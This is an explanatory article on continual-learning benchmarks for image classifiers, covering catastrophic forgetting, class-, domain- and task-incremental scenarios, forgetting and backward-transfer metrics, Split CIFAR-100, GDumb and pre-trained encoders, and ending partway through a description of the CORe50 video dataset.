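# Benchmarks for continual learning: class-incremental, domain-incremental and gradual-shift tests compared

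## What a continual-learning benchmark consists of and how it is scored

Continual learning studies how to train a model on data whose distribution changes over time, without the model losing what it learned earlier. Ordinary training avoids this problem because engineers collect the data first, shuffle it, and give the model a random mixture at every step. When important new data arrives, companies tend to retrain the whole network from scratch on old and new data together, according to *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024). Retraining works, but it takes a lot of computation and requires keeping all the old data.

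To compare methods that use fewer resources, researchers use benchmarks, which are fixed combinations of data, procedure and score that different groups can reuse. Most image benchmarks create the change in the data artificially, in one of three ways. A class-incremental test presents new classes a group at a time, as Split CIFAR-100 does with small labelled photographs. A domain-incremental test keeps the classes the same but changes the conditions under which they appear, as CORe50 does with videos of handheld objects. A gradual-shift test changes the mix of classes smoothly, often on a Gaussian schedule, in which each class's frequency rises and falls along a bell curve.

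### Catastrophic forgetting and the order of the data

A neural network makes all its predictions using one set of parameters, the numbers that store what it has learned. Training changes these parameters in small steps, each of which reduces the error on a small batch of examples. If the examples come in random order, every batch resembles the whole dataset, so when one step lowers accuracy on some class, a later batch containing that class restores it. If all the cats come first and all the dogs afterwards, the later steps fit the parameters to dogs alone, and accuracy on cats can collapse because no later batch contains a cat.

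This collapse is known as catastrophic forgetting, and its severity surprised researchers. Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues speculated in 1986 that the effects of a new task's many small updates on older tasks would mostly cancel out. McCloskey and Cohen in 1989, and Ratcliff in 1990, trained simple networks on one set of items and then on another, and found drastic losses on the first set after only a little training on the second. McCloskey and Cohen chose the word "catastrophic" because people forget much less. The same network can learn both sets when the examples alternate, so the forgetting isn't caused by a lack of capacity.

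*Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning* (Lopez-Paz and Ranzato, 2017) isolates the effect of the order in which a network sees its training data. It uses 20 tasks, each with 1,000 handwritten digits rotated by a fixed angle between 0 and 180 degrees. After one pass over the data, a network trained on the digits in shuffled order reached 83% accuracy, while a network of the same design trained task by task reached 53%. With five passes, the shuffled version rose to 89% and the ordered version fell to 43%, because the extra training on each new angle overwrote more of what the network had learned about the others.

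### The parts of a benchmark

A benchmark starts from source data, usually an existing collection of labelled images. The experimenter uses it to build a stream, the ordered sequence of examples on which the model trains. Most benchmarks divide the stream into tasks. A task is a segment that the experimenter treats as one unit, such as the examples from ten classes or one recording session, and a task boundary is the point between two consecutive tasks.

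The experimenter also decides what information and resources the method gets. A method may receive a task label with every example, or only a signal at each task boundary. In a task-free setting it receives neither, in training or in testing. Some well-known methods must be modified to run without boundary signals because they perform a step at each boundary, such as saving a copy of the network. The experimenter may also limit the method to a single pass, in which it uses each example about once, and usually limits how many old examples it may store.

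Finally, a benchmark has a score and a test set of examples that the model never trains on. Usually each task has its own test set, and the experimenter measures accuracy on all of them at several points during training.

The stream and the tasks are easy to confuse because the experimenter creates both at once in the common benchmarks. Korte, Bedhotiya and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Assumptions About Tasks in Continual Learning*, argue for distinguishing them. They trained a small network to imitate a second network whose parameters moved slowly along a fixed path, and they divided this path into 5, 10 or 50 tasks while holding the amount of computation constant. With more divisions, the network performed worse at the end on stretches of the path unlike the final one and better on stretches similar to it, even those far back in the stream. Korte and colleagues also point out that many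 benchmarks specify how to make a stream but assign classes to tasks at random, so two groups that report scores on the same benchmark may have trained on different sequences.

### Three scenarios

The most widely used classification of these tests comes from *Three types of incremental learning* (van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias, 2022). It describes each example by an input $x \in X$, a task label $c \in C$ (the paper calls a task a "context") and a label $y \in Y$ that distinguishes the classes within a task. Each scenario is defined by the function the model has to learn. In the paper's illustration, the model is trained first on cats and chickens, and later on dogs and ducks.

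| Scenario | Function to learn | Question at test time |
|---|---|---|
| Task-incremental | $f: X \times C \to Y$ | "Is it a cat or a chicken?" for a picture from the first task, "Is it a dog or a duck?" for one from the second |
| Domain-incremental | $f: X \to Y$ | "Is it a mammal or a bird?" |
| Class-incremental | $f: X \to C \times Y$ | "Is it a cat, a chicken, a dog or a duck?" |

The pictures and their order are the same in all three rows. In the task-incremental scenario, each picture comes with its task label, so an engineer could avoid forgetting entirely by training a separate network for each task. The challenge is to do better than that by sharing knowledge between tasks. In the domain-incremental scenario, the model is not given the task label and does not need it, because the possible answers are the same for every task. In the class-incremental scenario, the model must infer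 the task, at least implicitly. It must separate cats from dogs even though no part of the training stream contained both, which is very hard for neural networks that cannot store old examples.

None of this requires sharp boundaries. In the general formulation of van de Ven and colleagues, every single example in the stream comes from a mixture of the tasks:

$$e_t[i] \sim \sum_{c \in C} p_c^{t,i} D_c$$

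Here $e_t[i]$ is example $i$ at step $t$, $D_c$ is the data of task $c$, and $p_c^{t,i}$ is the probability that the example comes from that task. The probabilities over time form the schedule. A stream with sharp boundaries is the special case in which one probability is 1 and the rest are 0 until the task switches. In a gradual-shift test, the probabilities change smoothly. The schedule determines the order of the data and the scenario determines what the model is asked at the end, so any schedule can be combined with any scenario. For example, a gradual-shift test is class-incremental in this sense if the model must finally choose among all the classes, even though the stream has no boundaries.

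*Three types of incremental learning* includes such an experiment in its supplement. The ten handwritten digits form five pairs. Each pair fades in over 1,000 training steps, is the only pair in the stream for another 1,000 and then fades out, and the first pair returns at the end. With all ten digits as possible answers, a network without any protection against forgetting finished at 43% accuracy, compared with 20% on the version with sharp boundaries. The smooth transitions, the return of the first pair, or both may explain the higher score, and the experiment does not separate their effects. It does show how much some methods depend on boundaries. To run one of them (LwF, described below), the experimenters had to supply an artificial boundary every 100 steps, and it still scored no better than the unprotected network.

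### Three kinds of shift

The scenarios describe what the model must output. Statisticians have an older vocabulary for what changes in the data, which divides changes by which of three probabilities they affect. *Learning under Concept Drift* (2010), an overview of the subject, traces this division to Kelly and colleagues. $P(y)$ is how often each class occurs, $P(x \mid y)$ is what the members of a class look like, and $P(y \mid x)$ is which label is correct for a given input.

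In a label shift, $P(y)$ changes and $P(x \mid y)$ stays fixed, as when dogs become more common but look the same. In an appearance shift, $P(x \mid y)$ changes and $P(y)$ stays fixed, as when a camera moves from a bright room to a dark one and films the same objects equally often. In *Understanding Continual Learning Settings with Data Distribution Drift Analysis*, Lesort, Caccia and Rish (2021) call the first "virtual concept drift" and the second "domain drift". They reserve "real concept drift" for the remaining case, in which the inputs stay the same but $P(y \mid x)$ changes, so the same picture now has a different correct label.

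The definitions tend to overlook that a label shift can also change $P(y \mid x)$, which depends on $P(y)$ by Bayes' rule. For example, a photograph may be so blurred that it could equally well show a cat or a dog. The probability of "cat" is 50% if cats and dogs are equally common, but rises to 90% if cats become nine times as common as dogs, even though no photograph has been relabelled. The useful distinction is therefore whether examples the model has already seen keep their labels. Cossu, Giannini and colleagues (2026) make this distinction in *A Practical Guide to Streaming Continual Learning*.

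A class-incremental test produces an extreme label shift, in which most classes have zero frequency at any given time. A domain-incremental test produces an appearance shift. *Privacy-preserving continual learning methods for medical image classification* includes an unchanged $P(y)$ in its definition of this scenario. A gradual-shift test that mixes classes also produces a label shift, but one spread out over the stream.

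The kind of shift also depends on the choice of labels. Suppose the stream shows zeros and ones first, then twos and threes, and so on. This is a label shift if the labels are the ten digits. If the labels are "even" and "odd", the same stream has an appearance shift instead, because both labels stay equally common while the even digits change from 0 to 2 to 4. Researchers have run the digit benchmark both ways, so the dataset's name alone doesn't identify the kind of shift being tested.

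None of the three tests changes the correct label of an input, and Cossu and colleagues observe that such changes are rare in continual-learning research. They do happen outside the laboratory. In *Continual Visual Learning under Evolving Semantic Concept Shift*, Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues (2026) give the example of a driving system whose single category "vehicle" later has to be split into passenger, commercial and emergency vehicles. They also prove that if the pictures have the same distribution before and after such a change, no test that uses only unlabelled pictures can detect it better than chance. The usual measures of forgetting assume that everything the model once learned is still true, so a benchmark for this situation needs a different measure of success, one that counts keeping the old rule as a failure.

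### Average accuracy, forgetting and backward transfer

The standard scores all come from the accuracy matrix. Its entry $R_{i,j}$ is the model's accuracy on the test set of task $j$ after it has finished training on task $i$. The invented example below has three tasks, which could be three recording sessions of the same objects.

| | Test on session 1 | Test on session 2 | Test on session 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
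| After training on session 1 | 0.80 | – | – |
| After training on session 2 | 0.85 | 0.90 | – |
| After training on session 3 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.90 |

Average accuracy is the mean of the bottom row. For $T$ tasks the formula is

$$\text{Average accuracy} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{j=1}^{T} R_{T,j}$$

and here it gives (0.50 + 0.70 + 0.90) / 3 = 0.70.

Forgetting is the drop from the best earlier accuracy on a task to the accuracy at the end. Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues (2018), in *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning*, introduced it in this form, averaged over all tasks except the last:

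$$\text{Forgetting} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{j=1}^{T-1}\left(\max_{j \le l < T} R_{l,j} - R_{T,j}\right)$$

Session 1 peaked at 0.85 and ended at 0.50, a drop of 0.35. Session 2 dropped by 0.20. Forgetting is the mean of the two drops, 0.275.

Backward transfer, which Lopez-Paz and Ranzato had proposed a year earlier, starts from the accuracy just after the model learned the task, whether or not that was the peak:

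$$\text{Backward transfer} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{j=1}^{T-1}\left(R_{T,j} - R_{j,j}\right)$$

The differences are 0.50 − 0.80 = −0.30 and 0.70 − 0.90 = −0.20, with a mean of −0.25. A negative value means that later training hurt performance on earlier sessions. The two measures disagree slightly because session 2 improved the model's performance on session 1 before session 3 lowered it. Chaudhry and colleagues prefer the peak because it captures this rise and fall. However, the highest of several noisy measurements tends to be too high, so using the peak slightly exaggerates forgetting when test sets are small.

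Scores with the same name are not always comparable. *The CLEAR Benchmark* (2022), which introduced a test on real-world photographs, defines accuracy as the mean of all the filled cells in a matrix like this one, and backward transfer as the mean of the cells below the diagonal, with nothing subtracted. These definitions would give the example above an accuracy of 0.78 instead of 0.70 and a backward transfer of 0.68 instead of −0.25.

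Average accuracy and forgetting are best read together, because either can mislead alone. A model with 0% on the first task and 100% on the second has the same average accuracy as one with 100% and 0%, although the first model has forgotten everything and the other has learned nothing new. A model can score well on forgetting by learning little. In the rotated-digit experiment, Lopez-Paz and Ranzato also trained a separate small network for each angle. These networks forgot nothing, but their average accuracy was only 56% because each had just 1,000 digits to learn from.

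Accuracy also changes with the class balance of the test set, even when the classifier stays the same (*A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels*, 2026). A model that recognises 90% of cats and 60% of dogs scores 75% on an even mixture, and 87% if nine pictures in ten are cats. Class-incremental benchmarks avoid this problem by testing on a fixed set in which all classes are about equally common. It returns in test-then-train scoring, in which the model predicts each new example of the stream before training on it. Cossu and colleagues report that continual-learning researchers rarely use this method, although it is standard in data-stream mining. Lesort and colleagues suggest using final accuracy for a model that will be frozen before deployment, and a running total for one that keeps learning while in use. Gradual-shift tests have no natural rows for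 the matrix, so they use a generalised measure of forgetting and the area under the accuracy curve.

Forgetting and backward transfer depend on where the experimenter puts the task boundaries, even if the model never learns where they are, so a figure for forgetting means little unless the tasks are known. Filat, Hussain and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Taskification in Streaming Continual Learning*, tested this on 40 weeks of traffic data from a Czech internet provider. They divided the same stream into tasks of 9, 30 or 44 days and trained four methods to forecast the traffic. With 9-day tasks, the method that stores and reuses old examples had the best backward transfer of the four but also the worst forgetting, because its errors on old tasks ended far below where they had started but slightly above their lowest point. With 44-day tasks, its backward transfer was negative and ranked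 third. Some of the variation may come from rescaling the data within each task, which made the scale depend on the task boundaries.

### Recurring methods and reference scores

The same handful of methods appears in most comparisons.

- Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) estimates how much each parameter mattered for earlier tasks and penalizes changes to the important ones.
- Learning without forgetting (LwF) stores no old examples, and instead penalizes the network when its outputs on current inputs move away from those of a copy saved after the previous task.
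- Experience replay stores some past examples and mixes them into later training.
- GDumb collects a class-balanced store of examples as the stream passes and, when it is time to test, trains a new network on that store alone.
- DER++ is a form of replay that also stores the network's earlier outputs for each example and trains the network to reproduce them along with the correct labels.
- L2P (learning to prompt) leaves a large pre-trained network unchanged and learns a pool of small additional inputs, called prompts, from which it selects a few for each picture.
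- A frozen pre-trained encoder with a simple classifier converts each picture into a list of numbers using a network that never changes, and then, for example, assigns the picture to the class whose average list is nearest.

GDumb and the frozen encoder also serve as checks on a benchmark. GDumb learns only from the pictures it stores, and the frozen encoder's class averages don't depend on the order in which the pictures arrive. If either does as well as the more elaborate methods, the benchmark gives little evidence about learning from a changing stream.

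Interpreting a score requires references for very good and very bad performance on the same data. The good reference is training on all the data at once in random order (joint training), and the bad one is training on the stream with no protection against forgetting (sequential fine-tuning). Van de Ven and colleagues measured both on the five pairs of handwritten digits, with sharp boundaries between pairs, in all three scenarios. The table gives average accuracy in percent, with replay storing 100 examples per class.

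| | Task-incremental | Domain-incremental | Class-incremental |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential fine-tuning | 84.3 | 60.1 | 19.9 |
| EWC | 99.1 | 63.0 | 20.6 |
| LwF | 99.6 | 71.2 | 21.9 |
| Experience replay | 99.0 | 93.8 | 88.8 |
| Joint training | 99.7 | 98.6 | 98.2 |

The bad reference in the last column is the score expected of a network that gets only the most recent pair of digits right, since that pair makes up a fifth of the test. EWC closes 96% of the gap between the two references in the task-incremental scenario, about 8% in the domain-incremental one and 1% in the class-incremental one. Replay closes nearly 90% of the gap in both of the harder scenarios. Saying that EWC "prevents forgetting" could therefore be nearly true or almost entirely false on the same images, depending on what the network has to answer at test time.

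Sequential fine-tuning and joint training both have limits as references. In the task-incremental scenario, sequential fine-tuning is too weak a baseline, and van de Ven and colleagues recommend comparing against separate small networks, one per task. These reached 99.6% on the digits, more than either EWC or replay. Joint training can be outscored. In the single-pass experiment with rotated digits, Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's method scored 86% on the ordered stream, three points above a network trained on the shuffled data. Their method stored old examples and used them at every step, so it got more use out of each digit than one pass over shuffled data allows.

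## Class-incremental tests made by splitting a labelled dataset

The easiest way to make a continual-learning benchmark is to take an existing labelled dataset and present its classes a few at a time. It requires no new images, and the experimenter knows exactly when each class appears. Prabhu, Torr and Dokania (2020) found this design in almost all the recent work they reviewed in *GDumb*.

### Building Split CIFAR-100

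CIFAR-100 contains 60,000 colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in 100 classes. Each class has 500 pictures for training and 100 for testing. The usual version of Split CIFAR-100 divides these classes into ten tasks of ten.

1. Shuffle the list of 100 class names and cut it into ten groups of ten. Each group is a task.
2. Train the network on the 5,000 training pictures of the first task in random order, usually for several passes.
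3. Take those pictures away, except for any that the rules allow the method to store, and start the next task. The network gets ten more outputs, one for each new class.
4. After every task, test the network on all the classes so far, with every one of them as a possible answer.

The last test has 10,000 pictures and 100 possible answers, so guessing scores 1%.

*Tree-CNN* (2018) lists one such random division. Its third task consists of plains, leopards, castles, bees, raccoons, buses, rabbits, trains, worms and rays. Lions are in the second task and tigers in the seventh. At the end, the network must tell leopards, lions and tigers apart, although no task contained more than one of them.

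### 5-datasets and Split ImageNet-R

Two other benchmarks are built the same way from different data. In 5-datasets, each task is a whole dataset of ten classes: CIFAR-10 (small photographs of animals and vehicles), MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (clothing), SVHN (house numbers) and notMNIST (letters in many typefaces). Pictures from different tasks look so different that a network is unlikely to confuse them, so the benchmark mostly tests whether new training overwrites old knowledge.

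The replay results in *DualPrompt* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) fit this reading. On 5-datasets, experience replay reached 80% accuracy with 250 stored pictures, or 50 per dataset, while joint training reached 94%. On Split CIFAR-100, replay needed 5,000 stored pictures to reach 83%. Wang and colleagues treat 5-datasets as a side test because they don't expect anyone to want a digit classifier that later learns animals.

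Wang and colleagues also wanted a benchmark on which storing a few examples would not be enough, so they created Split ImageNet-R. It divides 200 classes at random into ten tasks of 20, with 24,000 images for training and 6,000 for testing. The source dataset, ImageNet-R, contains cartoons, graffiti, origami and other renderings of objects, along with photographs that standard networks get wrong. Images in the same class differ so much that a few examples represent it poorly.

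### Two origins, two different questions

The design goes back to two papers that appeared a few months apart and tested networks in different ways. In *Continual Learning Through Synaptic Intelligence*, Zenke, Poole and Ganguli (2017) trained a network on all of CIFAR-10 and then on five tasks of ten CIFAR-100 classes each. Each task had its own outputs, and the network chose only among that task's ten classes, which makes this a task-incremental test. Guessing scored 10%. In a companion experiment on digits, Zenke et al. explain that separate outputs avoid "crosstalk" at the output layer when the label distribution changes.

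*iCaRL* (Rebuffi, Kolesnikov and colleagues, 2016) made that crosstalk part of the problem. It required a class-incremental method to learn from a stream in which different classes occur at different times, to offer a competitive classifier for all the classes so far at any moment, and to keep its memory and computation bounded or growing very slowly with the number of classes. The last requirement rules out storing every picture and retraining. The experiments added the classes of CIFAR-100 in groups of 2, 5, 10, 20 or 50.

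Later papers used the CIFAR-100 photographs both for tests in which the network is told which few classes to choose from and for tests in which it is not. A high score on "split CIFAR-100" may therefore simply reflect that extra information.

### Overwritten weights and untrained borders

A class-incremental test combines two difficulties. The first is overwriting, the cause of catastrophic forgetting. The second is distinguishing classes that belong to different tasks, which would be difficult even without forgetting. In the *Tree-CNN* division, the second task requires the network to distinguish lions from men, palm trees, tanks, bowls and clouds, among others. The third requires it to distinguish leopards from castles, bees and buses. Neither task requires it to learn that leopards have spots and lions don't, so a network could solve both perfectly and still be unable to tell a lion from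 a leopard.

The task-incremental version removes this second difficulty, because the network never has to choose between a lion and a leopard. Replay reduces both difficulties by putting stored images of lions and new images of leopards in the same training batch.

### The bias towards recent classes

When a network fails a class-incremental test, its errors follow a pattern: it gives old pictures new labels. The arithmetic of the output layer explains why. The network first turns a picture $x$ into a list of numbers $\phi(x)$, its features. The output layer holds a list of weights $W_i$ for each class $i$ and computes the score $W_i \cdot \phi(x)$. A standard formula turns the scores into probabilities $p_i$. If the correct class is $y$, the gradient of the usual training error is

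$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_i} = \left(p_i - \mathbb{1}[i=y]\right)\phi(x)$$

where $\mathbb{1}[i=y]$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for all others. Each training step subtracts a small multiple of this gradient from $W_i$.

Suppose $i$ is "lion" and the stream now contains only leopards and castles. The indicator is then 0 for every picture, so every step subtracts a small multiple of $\phi(x)$ from the lion weights. In many networks the features cannot be negative, so these steps can only lower the lion score.

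Replay returns some pictures of old classes, such as lions, to training, but too few to balance the new classes. In *Online Continual Learning in Image Classification*, Mai, Li and colleagues (2021) trained networks in a single pass over 20 tasks of five CIFAR-100 classes each. Each step used ten new pictures and ten stored ones. In the last task, the new pictures come from five classes and the stored ones from nearly a hundred, so a new class appears about 20 times as often as an old one.

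With 5,000 stored pictures, experience replay gave 5,852 of the 9,500 test pictures from older classes (62%) one of the five newest labels. By Mai and colleagues' own counts, these were 72% of the mistakes on older classes, though they report 72% as the share of all older-class pictures. The network correctly labelled 63% of the pictures from the newest classes and about 15% of those from older classes.

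Much of this loss occurs in the output layer. An earlier method, iCaRL by Rebuffi and colleagues, classifies without that layer. It averages the features of each class's stored pictures and assigns a new picture to the class with the nearest average. These averages change with the features, whereas output weights for old classes go out of date. When Mai and colleagues added this classifier to plain experience replay, accuracy rose from 17.0% to 27.6%, so the features must have contained information about old classes that the output layer was not using. Joint training reached 49.7%, so the output layer's bias accounts for only part of the gap.

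### One name, many protocols

The name "Split CIFAR-100" specifies the images but little else about the test. In *Class-Incremental Learning*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2023) describe each split by the number of classes in the first task and the number added in each later task. Some experimenters give every task the same number of classes, and others put half the classes in the first task. A large first task lets the network learn a broad set of features before the incremental part begins.

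The grouping matters too. Most experimenters draw the groups at random, while Zenke and colleagues took consecutive classes from the dataset's own list. A third option is to use the 20 superclasses of CIFAR-100, each containing five related classes. Lions, leopards, tigers, bears and wolves then arrive together, so the network can learn the difficult borders between them directly. The borders it never trains, such as lion against bus, are easier.

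The class order may be fixed or random. Zhou and colleagues shuffle the classes once with a fixed random seed, 1993, so that every method faces the same sequence. Mai and colleagues draw new groups for each of 15 runs and average the results. A fixed order makes comparisons between methods more exact, but a method could happen to suit that order.

The number of training passes also varies. Mai and colleagues allowed one pass over each task, Wang and colleagues five, and Zenke and colleagues 60 on their first task. Papers also differ in how they choose settings such as the learning rate. Mai and colleagues observe that many experimenters choose these settings by running through the whole stream repeatedly, which is impossible with a real stream that passes only once. Mai and colleagues instead tune on a separate short stream.

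Storage rules vary especially widely. A method may store no pictures, 1,000, 2,000 or 10,000. The limit may be a fixed total, so that each class's share shrinks as classes arrive, or a fixed number per class, so that the store grows. Zhou and colleagues point out that the usual comparisons count stored pictures but ignore the memory that the model takes up. RPSNet, one of the methods in Wang and colleagues' comparison, adds 181 megabytes of parameters to its network, which is more than the entire uncompressed CIFAR-100 training set, at about 154 megabytes.

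"Accuracy" can mean the score after the last task or the mean of the scores after each task. The mean is higher because the early tests have few classes to choose from. For iCaRL on a 20-task version, Prabhu and colleagues list a mean of 58.8% and a final score of 42.9%.

These choices can matter far more than the method. In *Natural Gradient Descent for Online Continual Learning*, Khawand and Colliaux (2026) reused the single-pass protocol of Mai and colleagues to test a different optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into parameter changes. The table compares their plain version of experience replay with two others. All three store 5,000 pictures. Scores are final average accuracy in percent.

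| | Mai and colleagues | Khawand and Colliaux | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 20 of 5 classes | 20 of 5 classes | 10 of 10 classes |
| Passes per task | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Network at the start | Untrained | Untrained | Pre-trained on ImageNet |
| Experience replay | 17.0 | 21.4 | 82.5 |
| GDumb | 22.1 | – | 81.7 |
| Joint training | 49.7 | 49.7 | 90.9 |

The same method with the same number of stored pictures scores 17% or 83% on benchmarks with the same name. Even the first two columns differ by more than four points, although they nominally follow the same protocol. The new optimizer raised the score by 1.5 points, from 21.4% to 22.9%, which is less than the difference between the two laboratories' starting scores. Khawand and Colliaux's joint-training figure and its margin of error are both identical to the earlier ones, so they probably copied the result instead of measuring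 it again.

A published score is therefore hard to compare with scores outside its own table. A fair comparison requires running both methods and the references under the same protocol.

### GDumb: ignoring the stream

Even within a single protocol, a high score may not reflect learning from a changing stream. Prabhu and colleagues designed GDumb to test this. It trains only on a balanced store of pictures. When a new class arrives and the store is full, GDumb deletes a random picture from the largest class, so a store of 1,000 pictures ends up with ten from each of 100 classes. A replay method with a store of the same size also trains on all the other pictures as they pass, so it should do better.

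Prabhu and colleagues tested GDumb in ten published set-ups, and it matched or outperformed most of the methods that other researchers had designed for them. On Split CIFAR-10, a ten-class relative of Split CIFAR-100, GDumb reached 61.3% accuracy with 1,000 stored pictures, while the best rival in the comparison reached 49.3%. Prabhu and colleagues concluded that researchers in the field might be making less progress than they thought.

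One objection is that GDumb trains for longer on each stored picture. The other methods in the single-pass tests make one small update per batch, while GDumb goes through its store many times and uses strong data augmentation, which alters the pictures during training to add variety. Results from Mai and colleagues suggest that this explains part of the difference. With 10,000 stored pictures, GDumb scored 28.8% and plain experience replay scored 18.4%, but replay's score rose to 26.4% when it made five updates per batch instead of one.

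The bias towards recent classes explains more. GDumb avoids it because its training set is balanced. With the same 10,000 pictures, replay scored 31.0% using the nearest-average classifier and 32.0% using a short extra round of training on the store, both above GDumb. So the network had learned something from the passing pictures, but its biased outputs had hidden it.

GDumb also depends on having enough pictures per class. With 1,000 stored pictures in the single-pass test, it scored 10.4% and iCaRL scored 16.7%. On Split ImageNet-R, where 1,000 pictures means five per class, Wang and colleagues measured 38% for GDumb and 55% for experience replay. With 5,000 pictures, GDumb scored 65.9%, about the same as four replay methods, which scored between 64.6% and 66.7%.

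*GDumb* itself contains the clearest counterexample. In a version of Split CIFAR-100 with 20 tasks, several passes over the data and 2,000 stored pictures, GDumb finished at 24.1%, against 42.9% for iCaRL and 46.9% for BiC, a replay method that corrects the bias in the outputs. But GDumb beat both when the network started with 50 classes and then learned the other 50 one at a time, averaging 58.4% over the stream, against 47.1% for BiC and 44.2% for iCaRL.

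Prabhu and colleagues suggest that bias correction works better with fewer, larger tasks. The starting network may also matter. GDumb has about 20 pictures per class throughout the second version, and the same allowance gave it only 24.1% at the end of the first version, so the stored pictures alone can hardly explain its 58.4% in the second. The description of the set-up implies that GDumb began from the network already trained on 50 classes, which would have given it a large advantage unrelated to the stored pictures.

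GDumb's argument therefore holds for large stores and single-pass training, but not for small stores and longer training. GDumb's score is most useful as a third reference alongside sequential fine-tuning and joint training. When a replay method uses the same store and amount of training, only the margin by which it beats GDumb is evidence that it learned from the rest of the stream.

### Pre-trained encoders: learning the classes in advance

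The second challenge is that the network may have been trained on some of the test's classes before the stream begins. Since about 2022, many class-incremental experiments have started from a large network already trained on ImageNet, a collection of millions of labelled photographs. The larger version of ImageNet has about 21,000 classes, including lions, leopards, tigers and many other classes in CIFAR-100.

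This changes the most difficult part of the test. Lions and leopards never appear together in the stream, but they did in ImageNet, so the network has already learned features that separate them. It only has to match those features to the right labels. If the experimenter also freezes the network, new tasks cannot overwrite those features.

Split ImageNet-R avoids only part of the overlap. Wang and colleagues chose it partly because the training data of pre-trained networks usually includes ImageNet, which makes tests built from ImageNet unfair. Its pictures, such as cartoons and origami, are new to these networks, but they show ImageNet classes. A network already trained on photos of goldfish has to recognize a drawing of one, which is challenging but different from learning a new class.

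A simple way to check whether a method learns useful features from the stream is to compare it with a classifier trained on the features of a frozen encoder. *Random Representations for Continual Learning*, a project page by the Hyderabad research group Precog, reports that a linear classifier trained this way outperforms most methods that fine-tune the network or learn prompts during the stream. It also reports that even untrained random features outperform those that networks learn from scratch in a single pass. Both results suggest that the more elaborate methods learn few useful features from the stream.

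A frozen encoder does not guarantee a good score, however. On Split ImageNet-R, Wang and colleagues combined one with an ordinary output layer trained task by task, and it reached only 27%. How one fits the classifier evidently matters a great deal. Pre-training does not prevent forgetting on its own either. When they trained the whole network on the stream without protection against forgetting, it finished at 29%, compared with 79% for joint training.

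Their method, DualPrompt, reached 68%. Like L2P, it learns prompts for a frozen network, with one prompt shared by all tasks and another for each task. At test time it predicts which task a picture belongs to and adds that task's prompt. The prediction was right only 56% of the time, but supplying the correct task raised accuracy by less than four points, to 72%. Using only a shared prompt gave 63%. Wang and colleagues attribute the small effect of wrong predictions to the shared prompt and to the similarity between the tasks that the method confuses. Both explanations are consistent with most of the knowledge coming from the frozen network.

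Tang, Peng and Zheng (2023), in *When Prompt-based Incremental Learning Does Not Meet Strong Pretraining*, tested the dependence on pre-training by replacing the ImageNet network with a smaller one trained on only 50 classes of CIFAR-100. They froze this network and used prompt methods to add the other 50 classes in ten steps. DualPrompt, which had scored 86.5% on Split CIFAR-100 with the ImageNet network, averaged 26.8%, and L2P averaged 36.6%. Forgetting stayed below 5 points for both methods because they had learned so little.

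This experiment changes the amount of pre-training data, the size of the network and the overlap with the test classes together, so it can't show how much of the fall comes from overlap alone. It does show that the scores depend on strong pre-training, and that how much they depend on it is partly due to the method. Tang and colleagues' own method, which generates prompts for each picture and keeps statistics of the old classes' features, averaged 66.7% with the same weak pre-training.

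A 2024 study by Prabhu and others, cited by Korte and colleagues, found that prompt methods collapse when each task contains a single class. The stream then provides no borders between classes, even within tasks.

The best defence of pre-training is that hardly anyone today would build an image classifier without it, so a test that forbids it measures something few people need. Tang and colleagues accept this, and say they want methods that benefit from pre-training without relying heavily on it. The defence is reasonable for the claim that a method adapts an existing network efficiently, but it doesn't support the claim that the method can learn unfamiliar classes one after another. To show that, experimenters need to test on classes that the pre-training data did not contain, and should report the frozen encoder's score beside the method's.

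### Scores in 2025 and 2026

The room left for improvement depends on the version of the test, and with pre-training there is little. In 2022, DualPrompt was already within 4.4 points of joint training on Split CIFAR-100. *Vision and Language Synergy for Rehearsal Free Continual Learning* (Ma'sum, Pratama and colleagues, 2025) compares nine earlier methods on the ten-task version of Split ImageNet-R. Final accuracy ranges from 62.5% to 77.1%, and the three best methods are within about a point of each other. The top score, from ConvPrompt, is two points below the 79.1% that Wang and colleagues measured for joint training.

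That figure is not a firm ceiling, because it comes from a different paper and one way of training the network. Ma'sum and colleagues report that their own method, LEAPGen, improves final accuracy by up to 30% over earlier methods across CIFAR-100, ImageNet-R and a dataset of bird photographs. LEAPGen brings in even more outside knowledge, because it generates its prompts from descriptions of each class written by a GPT language model, such as "white flesh inside" for an apple. The gain is useful in practice, but the added knowledge makes the score even weaker evidence about learning from the stream.

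Ma'sum and colleagues also note that the nine methods still lose between 9 and 15 points from the first task to the last. Forgetting can't account for all of this loss, because the number of possible answers grows from 20 to 200, which would make the test harder for any classifier. Measured forgetting at the end is between 2 and 8 points.

Without pre-training and with a single pass over the data, experience replay with Khawand and Colliaux's improved optimizer scored 11.4% with 1,000 stored images, 22.9% with 5,000 and 23.9% with 10,000 in their 2026 experiments. Joint training scored 49.7%. Correcting the output bias recovers part of the gap. Mai and colleagues had reached 35.2% by 2021 with one such correction and a more selective form of replay. That is still more than 14 points below joint training, even though the method stores a fifth of the training set.

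The joint-training reference is low here because the network is small. On the same photographs, Wang and colleagues list 80.4% for joint training with a standard ResNet-18, a common mid-sized image network. The single-pass version from scratch therefore has the most room for improvement, and a better score on it is most likely to come from learning on the stream. The pre-trained version is closer to how engineers work, but its leading methods now score so close together that a change of encoder or protocol could easily outweigh the differences between them.

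## Domain-incremental tests built from recorded object videos

Splitting a labelled dataset changes which classes the model sees, but a household robot has to keep recognizing the same object across settings, such as a cup that is in the kitchen in the morning and in the garden in the evening. Testing this requires many views of the same object under different conditions, which ordinary photo collections such as ImageNet don't provide. Lomonaco and Maltoni (2017) recorded the *CORe50* video dataset for this purpose.

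### Recording CORe50

The dataset contains 50 household objects, five in each of ten categories, such as cups, cans, scissors and remote controls. An operator held each object at arm's length and turned it smoothly while a camera filmed from the operator's point of view. Each video lasts 15 seconds, or about 300 frames. The operator repeated this for all 50 objects in 11 sessions, eight indoors and three outdoors, with different backgrounds and lighting. The operator switched hands between sessions, and the hand often covered part of the object.

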